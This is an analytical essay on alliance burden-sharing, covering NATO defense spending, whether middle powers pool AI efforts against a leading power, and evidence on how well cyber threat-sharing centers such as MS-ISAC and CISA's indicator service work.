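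At the 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO allies promised to raise defense spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core military needs and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and defending networks. In *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*, Kiratli attributes the promise largely to American demands, including Trump's threat to encourage Russian aggression against allies that spent too little.

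Defense spending then rose quickly. NATO leaders' Ankara declaration of July 8, 2026 put the 2025 increase in core defense spending by European members and Canada at more than $139 billion, which includes inflation and exchange-rate changes. According to NATO (2026), the rise in constant 2021 prices was just over $90 billion, or nearly 20%, and brought these countries' spending to 2.3% of their combined GDP, up from 1.4% in 2014. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian research center, reports expected 2026 totals of about $634 billion for these countries and $850 billion for the United States.

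The ranking of members has also changed. The table combines the 1964 figures with 2026 estimates reported by ICDS and, for the largest members, by Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026). The 1964 and 2026 figures are based on slightly different definitions of spending and income.

| Country | 1964 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 3.17% |
| Britain | 7.0% | 2.56% |
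| France | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Germany (West Germany in 1964) | 5.5% | 2.69% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.65% |
| Poland | not a member | 4.68% |
| Lithuania | not a member | 5.33% |

Estonia (5.11%) and Latvia (4.92%) also spend a larger share than the United States. The exploitation hypothesis still describes part of the alliance, since the United States spends a larger share than the other members on average. But nearness to Russia now matters more than size. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which the member that values defense most pays most, whether because of its wealth or its location.

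Fear of Russia and fear of American withdrawal grew at the same time, and the spending figures are not enough to fully separate their effects. According to ICDS, the share of NATO spending that came from Europe and Canada rose from 30.3% in 2021 to about 36% in 2024, a period that included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It then jumped by 4.6 points in 2025, Trump's first year back in office. This timing suggests that fear of abandonment was an important additional reason to spend more, although governments plan much of a year's budget the year before, and the share also rises when American spending falls. ICDS expects the share to rise by only about two more points in 2026.

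The four-member example shows why doubt about an ally's protection can raise contributions when appeals do not. If the second member thinks there is an even chance that the largest member's ten units will not be there in a crisis, it buys about 1.7 units instead of none. The two smallest still buy nothing, because they can now free-ride on the second. The logarithm overstates the effect because it makes having no protection infinitely bad, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it.

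However, doubt about the largest member's commitment also weakens deterrence. In the example, the alliance has 11.7 units if that member keeps its word and 1.7 if it does not, so an enemy that shares the doubt has more reason to attack. In *Don’t Look Back in Ankara* (2026), Davide Genini of Dublin City University credits the Trump administration with evening out the burden but considers NATO's credibility as a deterrent broken. Doubt also does not make every ally contribute more. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that because the United States has threatened its allies without leaving, Europeans who refuse to believe that its commitment has changed can continue to do nothing. Spain still rejects the 5% target, and ICDS expects Slovenia to spend 1.61% in 2026, below even the 2014 target.

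### What an AI-equipped rival changes

An American nuclear missile can deter an attack on Denmark, but an American company's well-defended network does not keep intruders out of a Danish hospital. More of the benefit of defense against an AI-equipped rival therefore goes to whoever pays for it, and Sandler's model suggests that members will free-ride less when protecting their own systems than they did under nuclear deterrence. The shared parts of the defense are still prone to the free-riding that Olson and Zeckhauser described.

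| Part of the defense | Can the provider withhold it? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in shared software and publishing patches | Not once the patch is public | Serious underfunding |
| Free, openly published security tools | Not once they are public | Underfunding, unless one large provider gains enough to pay |
| Intelligence about attackers | Yes, and wide sharing can reveal how the provider got it | Members can charge one another for it, in money or in kind |
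| Access to a closed AI model | Yes, and each use takes up computing power | Funding close to what users are willing to pay |
| Guarding one's own network | Mostly, since the owner benefits first | Each owner pays, but ignores the danger to its neighbors |

The same AI system can produce one good that people will pay for and another that they will not, depending on whether the good can be withheld. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic could withhold its model but not the repairs that participants published.

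AI may make finding and fixing flaws much cheaper, but that alone won't close the gap. If a unit of defense costs 0.5 instead of 1, the largest of the four members buys 20 units, while the best total for the group rises to 32. Everyone is better protected, but the group still buys only 63% of what it should. The shortage will be worst for programs like the shared library with a thousand users, because no user will buy a large amount of defense, as the largest member does when it buys ten units at the original cost.

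NATO's spending targets may not help much with this. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), 17 allies expect to meet the 1.5% target for related investments this year, but only five expect to meet the 3.5% target for core defense. This fits the joint-product model, since a government keeps many of the benefits of stronger domestic infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the 1.5% category is broad enough to include spending that governments had already planned. Either way, a country can meet the 1.5% target by protecting its own networks, without paying for patches that others use.

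### Making contribution worthwhile

Olson's general remedy for free-riding was the selective incentive, a benefit that only contributors receive. With AI, such benefits could include access to a strong model, early private warnings and expert help during an attack. At the Ankara summit, the allies said they were building a shared cloud for military use and adopting powerful AI models. They could make access to either depend on a member's contribution, which they could never do with nuclear deterrence.

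In the four-member example, suppose access to a model is worth a little more than 2 to each of the three smaller members, and the alliance charges each of them 2 for it. They will pay, and their dues will cover exactly the six missing units. But the largest member can then cut its own purchase from ten units to four, which leaves the total at ten. Selective incentives shift the burden toward smaller members, but they increase the total only if the largest member also commits to a minimum purchase.

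Excluding members who don't pay also has drawbacks. Keeping a warning from a town that has not paid saves almost nothing and leaves the town exposed. Dues can also shrink a group. Members left one US threat-sharing center after it began to charge. Exclusion is most harmful when members' networks are connected and the group is only as secure as its weakest member. Such a group may do better to pay its weakest members to protect themselves than to charge them for joining.

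## Do weaker states unite against the strongest one?

Free-riding weakens existing alliances. Weaker states may also never form one, because each can leave the work to others or join the strongest state instead. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which of these choices is normal. Their evidence bears on whether middle powers will pool their efforts. Middle powers are countries such as France, Japan and Canada that have large economies but far less AI capacity than the United States or China.

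### Balancing, buck-passing and bandwagoning

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states balance against power. No world government protects the weak, so any state strong enough to dominate the rest gives them a reason to arm or ally. The coalition that defeated Napoleon is a standard case, and it formed slowly. Austria and Prussia made terms with France after losing wars to it, and both sent troops to join Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. They changed sides in 1813, after Napoleon had lost most of that army, and helped beat him at Leipzig.

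In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, which depend on a rival's nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions as well as its strength. This explains why Western Europe allied with the United States in 1949. The United States had the larger economy and the only nuclear weapons, but the Soviet army was close by and seemed more dangerous.

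Balancing is a burden, so a threatened state may try to leave it to another, which is called buck-passing. In the 1930s, France relied on its border fortifications and waited for British help, while Britain kept its army small and relied on the French one. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) traced this to a belief that defenders had the advantage, which led each country to think its ally could hold out. In 1914, governments believed that attackers had the advantage, so they feared that an ally would collapse quickly and followed one another into war.

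Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side. Some states do it out of fear, but Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, emphasized the hope of gain. Italy stayed out of the Second World War until June 1940, when France was close to defeat, and then joined Germany to share in the winnings.

### What the historical record shows

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances in Europe and in the wider maritime system over the last five centuries to test whether states treat a leading sea power differently from a leading land power. In Europe, states often formed coalitions against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. Coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer, and they became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

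Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a strong land power may want its neighbors' territory. The pattern spans five centuries, but it rests on few independent cases because only a handful of countries have led at sea.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compared eight case studies from more than 2,000 years, looking beyond modern Europe, and found no general tendency toward balance. Weaker states often failed to cooperate, or were unsure which rival was the real danger until it was too late. In ancient China, for example, six states repeatedly allied against Qin. Qin made separate deals with some of them to break up the alliances, then conquered all six between 230 and 221 BCE.

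Eight cases are enough to refute the claim that balancing reliably succeeds, but not to show how often it fails. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, similarly concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. The evidence might be consistent with a weaker version in which states feel pressure to balance but the system does not necessarily end up balanced.

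### When the lead is in technology

A country that leads in AI, like a sea power, has something to sell that weaker states want. If it mainly offers access to its models, the historical record suggests that more states will join it than oppose it. It would be bandwagoning for profit if, as in one future Chatham House describes, some middle powers committed fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

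The comparison with sea powers is weaker if the leader uses its models to attack. Distance gave many countries some protection from a sea power's army, but it gives them almost none from network intrusions. Walt's theory would then predict more balancing, since the leader can attack from anywhere and has shown hostile intentions. But victims often struggle to prove who broke in, and that kind of uncertainty delayed balancing in the cases Wohlforth and colleagues studied.

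Cyberattacks may also make buck-passing more tempting than Christensen and Snyder's theory implies. The theory predicts that allies will hurry to help one another when attackers have the advantage, because one ally's defeat exposes the next. But a breach of Portugal's tax office does not bring an enemy closer to Finland unless the two countries share software or networks.

### What middle powers have agreed so far

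Most of the joint projects with government money behind them are European, and few have produced anything yet.

| Project | Participants | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission | €800 million in private commitments over five years, plus public computing time | Launched December 2, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027 |
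| AI gigafactories | EU, national governments and private bidders | Up to €10 billion in public money, with a hoped-for €20 billion in private money | Bidding opened July 30, first sites due around mid-2028 |
| Joint industrial AI project (IPCEI-AI) | 19 EU countries | More than €10 billion planned | Announced in September |
| Hosting for Apertus, a Swiss open model | Public and commercial computing centers in several countries | Shared computing capacity | In use since 2025 |

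EFAI comes closest to being a joint AI developer. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports €800 million in private commitments, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion.

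*Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), from the automated news digest Le Fil IA, reports that the laboratory will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, and will get 100 million hours a year on AI chips. If that figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Noetra, a Japanese project with investment from 44 companies and organizations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips.

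The gigafactories would be much larger. Each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and together the seven would more than double the EU's current AI computing power (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). But governments had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened, and the chips will be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The 19 countries in the industrial project want to build a European AI ecosystem (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*).

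Companies are making their own agreements. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged in early December to work together on chips, computing capacity and industrial models. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* also reports that 80 companies presented about 30 further projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

Apertus shows that pooling can work on a small scale. Taylor and Tan (2025) reported in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that users' requests might go to computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia. One of the Swiss hosts is Amazon, so even this network depends partly on an American company.

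Sharing evaluations costs far less than building models. Government testing bodies from nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Kenya, and from the EU formed a network in November 2024 and have since run joint tests. The United States was a founding member, so the others are pooling knowledge with the leader's government rather than uniting against it. Private money is also available for independent work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million in grants for projects, including ones that would use middle powers as neutral evaluators.

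These projects matter for pooled defense mainly because they could give members models or computing power that the leader cannot switch off, though none of them has cyber defense as its main purpose.

### Is a joint frontier model worth the money?

The main argument for pooling is that if seven countries each train a model with a seventh of their combined computing power, their best model will be weaker than one they could have built together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It argued that Europe and other middle powers could still build frontier models within a few years by combining existing and planned capacity, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

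The blueprint also counted 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who have moved to American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

A joint developer would give its members access to its models and a say in how they behave. AMC Insights (2026) suggests that a group of democracies might put more weight on trustworthiness for government use than competing private laboratories do, although nothing guarantees this. It also acknowledges that chips and electricity have been harder to pool than money, because training a frontier model has required enormous numbers of chips in one place.

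The most obvious objection is the cost. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, or roughly 0.6% of the combined annual economic output of the G7 countries without the United States. They could afford it, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 alone. Much of that spending serves paying customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in model development. But those customers also give the American companies revenue to pay for their computers, which a new coalition would not have.

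Leicht has argued both sides of whether middle powers should compete at the AI frontier. In February, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advised them to compete instead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. Leicht's *The Moonshot* argues that if frontier models are vital and American supply is unreliable, any sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier. But it also notes that even firms near the frontier are struggling and see little business in being second-best.

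In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) treat building a joint model as a bet on how fast AI will improve and how far the best models will stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a coalition would spend heavily to build something only slightly better than what it could get for free. If the gap is large and progress is fast, access to the best models becomes vital, but a coalition also has the least chance of catching up. The gap of six to seven months that Epoch AI found in October is large enough to matter for cyber defense. A joint laboratory that starts in 2027 would need to get within six months of the frontier before it could protect its members better than the best downloadable model.

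National rivalry makes every schedule longer. Brookings describes EU countries competing over who hosts the computers, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had its own capital, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no product that any one party had to deliver, and it never produced a competitor to the large American cloud companies. By these criteria, EFAI is more promising than Gaia-X because it has money and a laboratory to run, but no government has yet agreed to buy what it makes.

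### Splitting a coalition

A leader can weaken a coalition by dealing with its members separately. Suppose ten countries consider splitting the $100 billion cost of a joint model that is worth $15 billion to each of them. Each would pay $10 billion and gain $5 billion. The leader then offers one country cheap access to its own models, worth slightly more than $5 billion, if it stays out. The other nine would now pay $11.1 billion each and gain $3.9 billion, so the leader can buy off the next country with a smaller offer. After two more offers, of about $2.5 billion and $0.7 billion, six countries are left. Each would have to pay $16.7 billion for something worth $15 billion, so they give up. The leader has spent about $12 billion to stop a project that would have made the ten countries $50 billion better off.

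A country that foresees the collapse will accept even less. The example also assumes that a country loses access to the model when it leaves the coalition. If the coalition publishes its model for anyone to download, a country can leave and still use it, so the project may fail even if the leader offers nothing.

The members can protect themselves by paying in advance. If all ten had irrevocably contributed their $10 billion, the leader would have to offer each country more than $15 billion to give up its access, and the project would still go ahead. Brookings proposes a looser version, in which members get access in return for continued contributions, commit to long-term purchases, and decide large allocations by supermajority so that no single country can block them.

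Threats work the same way as offers, and may require less of the leader. In 1800 Russia, Sweden, Denmark-Norway and Prussia formed a league to resist British searches of their merchant ships. Britain attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in April 1801, and the league fell apart within months. The Russian tsar, who was the league's main sponsor, had been murdered a few days before the battle, which also contributed.

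The United States already leads a grouping that could compete with an independent coalition. Pax Silica is an agreement on the supply chains for AI, including chips, minerals and energy, and Brookings counts 24 signatories. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Its immediate target seems to have been the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (2026) reports in *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* that the body has 29 founding members. But the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover a project like EFAI. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter, so it is evidence of what some officials were considering,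 not of American policy.

### Allies of the leader

The United States has the best AI companies and also protects most European countries, Japan and South Korea. Walt's theory explains why these allies tolerate this, since Russia, China and North Korea are closer and more threatening. It also suggests they might stop if the United States came to seem more threatening. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) notes that Trump again threatened to take control of Greenland before the July summit, and later avoided a direct question about whether the United States would help allies under attack. In June, Washington temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models.

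European allies still rely on the United States for much of their surveillance and other military support, and some of the equipment they are buying to fill the gaps is American. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to an independent AI coalition with license conditions on chips, stricter cloud contract terms, trade measures on semiconductors or pressure through its security relationships. Russia's neighbors have the most to lose from that security pressure, and they also spend the largest share of income on defense of any allies. They may therefore be the hardest to recruit for a coalition that needs their money. Poland has joined EFAI, but none of the Baltic states has.

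Allies have some leverage over the United States because the American AI industry needs Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider control of such chokepoints valuable in almost every future they examine. Brookings warns that using it as a threat would provoke the confrontation that allies want to avoid, and notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment produced abroad. Both can be right if the leverage works best as an unstated reason for Washington not to start cutting off supplies.

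Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to a related plan for Europe to combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra expects this to deepen Europe's dependence, since the American companies would gain a hold on the industries that give Europe its bargaining power.

So far, US allies have mostly cooperated with the United States while trying to depend on it less. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, but the EU signed in late June, the same month that Washington restricted Anthropic's models. Five months later, France and six other EU countries launched EFAI, which will still depend largely on American chips unless Europe finds another supplier.

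## How well do cyber threat-sharing centers work?

Sharing warnings costs far less than building a joint AI model and requires much less commitment from the partners. Companies and public bodies have also done it long enough for researchers and auditors to measure some of the results.

### What members share and how it travels

Suppose someone in a county office opens a malicious attachment, and the county's security staff work out what happened. The simplest things they can share are indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of the attack, such as the internet address the program contacted or the file's signature (a short code that identifies that exact file). They can also describe the attackers' tactics, such as posing as a supplier and then looking for backups to destroy. An incident report adds what the attack damaged and how the county recovered.

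Indicators are easy to use but go out of date quickly. A firewall can block an address within seconds of receiving it, but the attacker can rent another, and changing one character in a file gives it a new signature. Attackers find it harder to change their tactics, so descriptions of those tactics stay useful for longer. Someone has to read the descriptions and decide how to respond, although AI tools now do part of the reading.

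The county sends its findings to a sharing center. Its staff check them, remove details that would identify the county, and convert them into a standard machine-readable format, usually STIX. Other members' systems automatically collect the converted findings, block the reported address, and search their own records for earlier contact with it. Many items carry a label that limits whom recipients may share them with.

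Centers also warn members directly. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026) describes how the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves American state and local governments, responded to the conflict with Iran. Nearly 3,700 people joined its emergency call on March 3, 2026. The next day, its staff looked for member networks that Iran-linked groups might attack and alerted 57 organizations in under an hour. Kizzee, a senior vice president at the center, does not say whether any of the 57 would have been hacked without the alert.

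The bodies that run such exchanges differ mainly in who may join and who pays.

| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | Organizations in one sector | Members, sometimes with government help | Members |
| National CERT | A government team that serves a whole country | Taxpayers | Everyone for general warnings, affected organizations and foreign counterparts for sensitive ones |
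| Commercial alliance | Security companies | Members, in threat data as well as money | Members, who use it to protect their customers |
| Open community | Anyone | Volunteers and donors | Anyone |

Members of an ISAC face similar attackers and often use similar equipment, so one member's warning is likely to matter to the rest. A national CERT can reach organizations that haven't joined a sharing group. Security companies see attacks on customers in many countries, but they compete with one another.

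### How much the feeds miss

Leading sellers of threat indicators employ expert analysts and charge about $100,000 to $650,000 a year, but two of them listed mostly different indicators for the same attackers. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared these two market leaders, which issued 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators between 2013 and 2018. Both said they tracked the same 22 groups of attackers. For those groups, on average only 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file signatures appeared in both feeds. When both sellers did list an indicator, the slower one was more than a month behind on average, though this figure is based on only 44 cases. Four large free feeds contained less than 1% of either seller's indicators.

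The overlap between the two sellers' feeds gives a rough idea of how much they missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. If two people fish the same lake independently, and 13% of the first person's catch already carries the second person's tag, the second has probably caught about 13% of all the fish. In a comparison covering five months of 2018, 13% of the first seller's indicators were also in the second's feed, and 1.3% of the second's were in the first's. By this reasoning, the second seller saw about 13% of what there was to find and the first about 1.3%, so a customer who bought both feeds would have seen about 14% (1 − 0.87 × 0.987).

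But the two sellers were probably not independent. If they watched customers in different countries, their feeds would overlap less than chance predicts, and the calculation would understate how much they saw. If both noticed mainly the most conspicuous attacks, the calculation would overstate how much they saw.

Pooling helps most when feeds overlap little, because each then adds something new. But the 14 professionals Bouwman's team interviewed, who used paid feeds, worried little about poor coverage. They preferred short, carefully chosen lists because false alarms used up their analysts' time. A coalition that merges every member's list may therefore give small members more than they can handle.

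### How long a warning stays useful

For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about six million items in the STIX format that ten public sources had shared between 2014 and 2023. More than 90% were web links or signatures of malicious files. The sources shared links quickly, posting about 72% of them by the day the links appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with dozens of security scanners.

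They were much slower with file signatures, which matters because 54% of malicious files are active for only 24 hours, according to earlier research that Jin and colleagues cite. AI is likely to make this worse, because if an attacker can easily produce a different file for each victim, a signature from one victim won't help the next.

The volume was also small. The sources shared an average of 2,063 distinct items a day, while the testing institute AV-TEST registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. The comparison is crude because many of those programs are slight variations on one another. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that security software could use to detect an attack, which is better evidence of wasted effort. In addition, 19% of the entries about attackers contained incorrect information.

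### An open community during the pandemic

Most sharing groups restrict membership, partly to keep out free-riders. In March 2020, Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos started the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which anyone could join and which made its results public. It had more than 4,000 members within three months. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined it openly as researchers and tracked its list of malicious domains.

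Of the 738 people the coalition admitted to its group for volunteer submissions, only 47 submitted any indicators, and ten of those supplied 90% of the total. To avoid blocking innocent sites, the organizers normally published a domain only if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners had already flagged it, and only 5.14% of the volunteers' domains met that requirement. Most of the published list came from security companies.

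The companies that manage domain names, or Google through its browser warnings, had already acted against 58.4% of the domains on the list before the coalition listed them. The list was more useful against domains with pandemic-related names, the threat it was meant for, since others had acted first against only 25.1% of those. But such domains made up just 2.6% of the list, because the scanners mostly recognized familiar kinds of fraud.

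The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from Quad9, a free service that blocks connections to malicious sites. Before it adopted the coalition's list in May 2020, it blocked as few as 30% of the listed domains. Afterwards it blocked nearly all of them, which protected people who had never heard of the coalition.

Silent members did little direct harm, since copying a list doesn't use it up, and many probably had no findings to share. They may have done more harm indirectly. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that some members held back because they did not trust so many strangers with sensitive findings, or feared that other firms would profit from them. Activity peaked about ten days after the start, and by July members were posting fewer than ten messages a day in the public channels. The organizers did not introduce a tool for members to check one another's submissions until June, when most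 had already lost interest.

Later work attributes more of the problem to firms that receive threat data and don't share it. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, put traceable marks in files and tracked what security companies did with the information. According to SC Media, the researchers sent harmless but suspicious-looking files to 30 companies. About 20 analyzed the files, but only about five shared what they learned. Bottlenecks also formed at a few companies that pass on most of the information. But when a warning did spread, it almost always led somebody to disrupt the threat.

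### The American government's automated channel

In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which agencies, companies and foreign partners can exchange cyber threat indicators automatically. A 2024 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the volume of shared indicators dropped by 93%, The Record reported. Most of the drop in volume came from one federal agency that stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants who would supply data.

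A follow-up, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extended the figures to 2024.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared items depended little on the number of participants. Half the participants left in 2021, but volume fell by only 18%. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. A hundred participants depend on that company, much as NATO's smaller members depended on the United States. If the company leaves, volume will probably collapse again.

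The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $11 per item in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024. The drop does not necessarily mean better value, because one large automated supplier can add millions of items without stopping more attacks. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all private companies. Those the auditors interviewed found the service useful, but satisfied users may well have been more likely to reply.

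### What happened when MS-ISAC began to charge

For more than 20 years, federal money let state and local governments join MS-ISAC for free. In March 2025, CISA said it would end this support, and National Law Review's *MS-ISAC Loses Funding and Cooperative Agreement with CIS* (2025) reported that the agency expected to save $10 million. That is about $540 per member. The funding agreement expired on September 30, 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025).

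On that day the center had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, about 70% fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). The remaining members included 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies with their own memberships. Another 2,895 local bodies belonged through 15 states that had paid for all their localities.

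The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, argues in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the cuts barely hurt MS-ISAC's threat intelligence. Federal sources had supplied more than 35% of the data MS-ISAC took in, but on average less than 2% of that was both unique and shareable. Most of its information comes from security software and sensors on members' own networks. The federal government had funded only about 200 of its more than 1,100 network sensors.

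The nonprofit has a reason to sound confident because it needs to sell memberships, but other figures support its claims. By June 2026, data from these sources had declined only slightly, so the members who left must have supplied little of it. The same pattern appeared in the pandemic coalition.

The state and local officials who warned about the cuts were mostly talking about the protection of members that left. Washington State withdrew because of a budget deficit, and a spokeswoman for its technology agency said that nearly 500 local bodies lost "a shared operating picture". John Matelski of the National Association of Counties said that governments without such services were more vulnerable. Those governments may also find it harder to get affordable cyber insurance. The center's intelligence can remain good while thousands of towns stop receiving it.

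Kentucky left for a different reason. It reviewed its own security programs and concluded that membership was not a good use of its money. But Kizzee cites a 2025 study that put the market value of the center's services at more than $200,000 for a single organization. That is what the same services would cost elsewhere, and membership can be worth much less to Kentucky, which already had its own programs, or to a small town, which may use only a few of the services.

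Free-riding explains little of the loss of members, because a town that leaves stops receiving most of the services. Some former members may be counting on CISA's remaining free tools and its briefings every two months, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration has cut CISA too, and many state and local officials doubt how far they can rely on it.

Lack of money and bad timing explain more of the departures. Many states had already passed their annual budgets when the fees arrived, and Connecticut, which found the money, was unsure whether it could keep paying. The center subsidizes 254 of its 1,592 jurisdictions with budgets below $25 million. If timing was the main problem, members should have returned under the state budgets that took effect on July 1, 2026. If they did not, the likelier cause is a lasting shortage of money or the low value of membership.

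Low value also explains a large part of the loss, because many of the center's 18,574 members barely used its services. Its real-time feeds had just over 7,500 subscribers, so even if each subscriber was a separate member, about 60% of members never took the feeds. By June thousands of members had neither canceled nor paid, and the center had begun to remove them, starting with those that used few of its services. The 70% fall in membership therefore overstates the loss of protection.

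A service that a town values little can still be worth buying for it, because the town ignores the danger that a break-in on its own systems poses to its neighbors. The 15 states that bought memberships for their localities solved part of this problem. The experiment is confounded because a $1 billion federal grant program for state and local cybersecurity was expiring at the same time. Comparing break-ins at places that left with break-ins at similar places that stayed would be a better test than counting members.

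### Why members keep quiet

A company that reports an attack may be sued by customers or shareholders and may damage its reputation, risks that its fellow members do not share. Security companies have another reason to hold back, because they sell threat information. Jesus, Bains and Chang argue in *Sharing Is Caring* that most feeds come from specialized businesses with a commercial interest in not publishing quickly enough to help everybody. Secrecy can also protect defenders, since attackers who see their address on a public list know they have been found.

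The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried to remove the legal risk by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the government or one another. The law expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the current extension ends on December 11, 2026.

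Thirty-five business groups have asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argue that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long extension only if Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies over users' speech.

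The lapses offer some evidence of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there had not been "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, so a permanent end could do more damage.

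But legal protection was not enough to keep organizations in Automated Indicator Sharing, which lost 65% of its participants between 2020 and 2024, when the law was fully in force. Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions to cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk.

The EU has made some reporting compulsory. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 covers sectors such as energy, health and public administration. After learning of a significant incident, an organization must send an early warning to its national incident response team (CSIRT) or regulator within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Governments must set maximum fines of at least €10 million for the most important operators that break the rules. Under the directive, reporting does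 not in itself increase an organization's liability. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are already using, starting in September 2026.

A legal duty to report takes the decision away from the victim, who might prefer to keep quiet. But the report goes to an authority, and other organizations benefit only if that authority passes on what it learns. A 24-hour deadline is also too slow for many indicators, since about half of malicious files are no longer active by then. It works better for information about tactics and unpatched flaws. A company that reports only to avoid a fine also has little reason to send more than the minimum.

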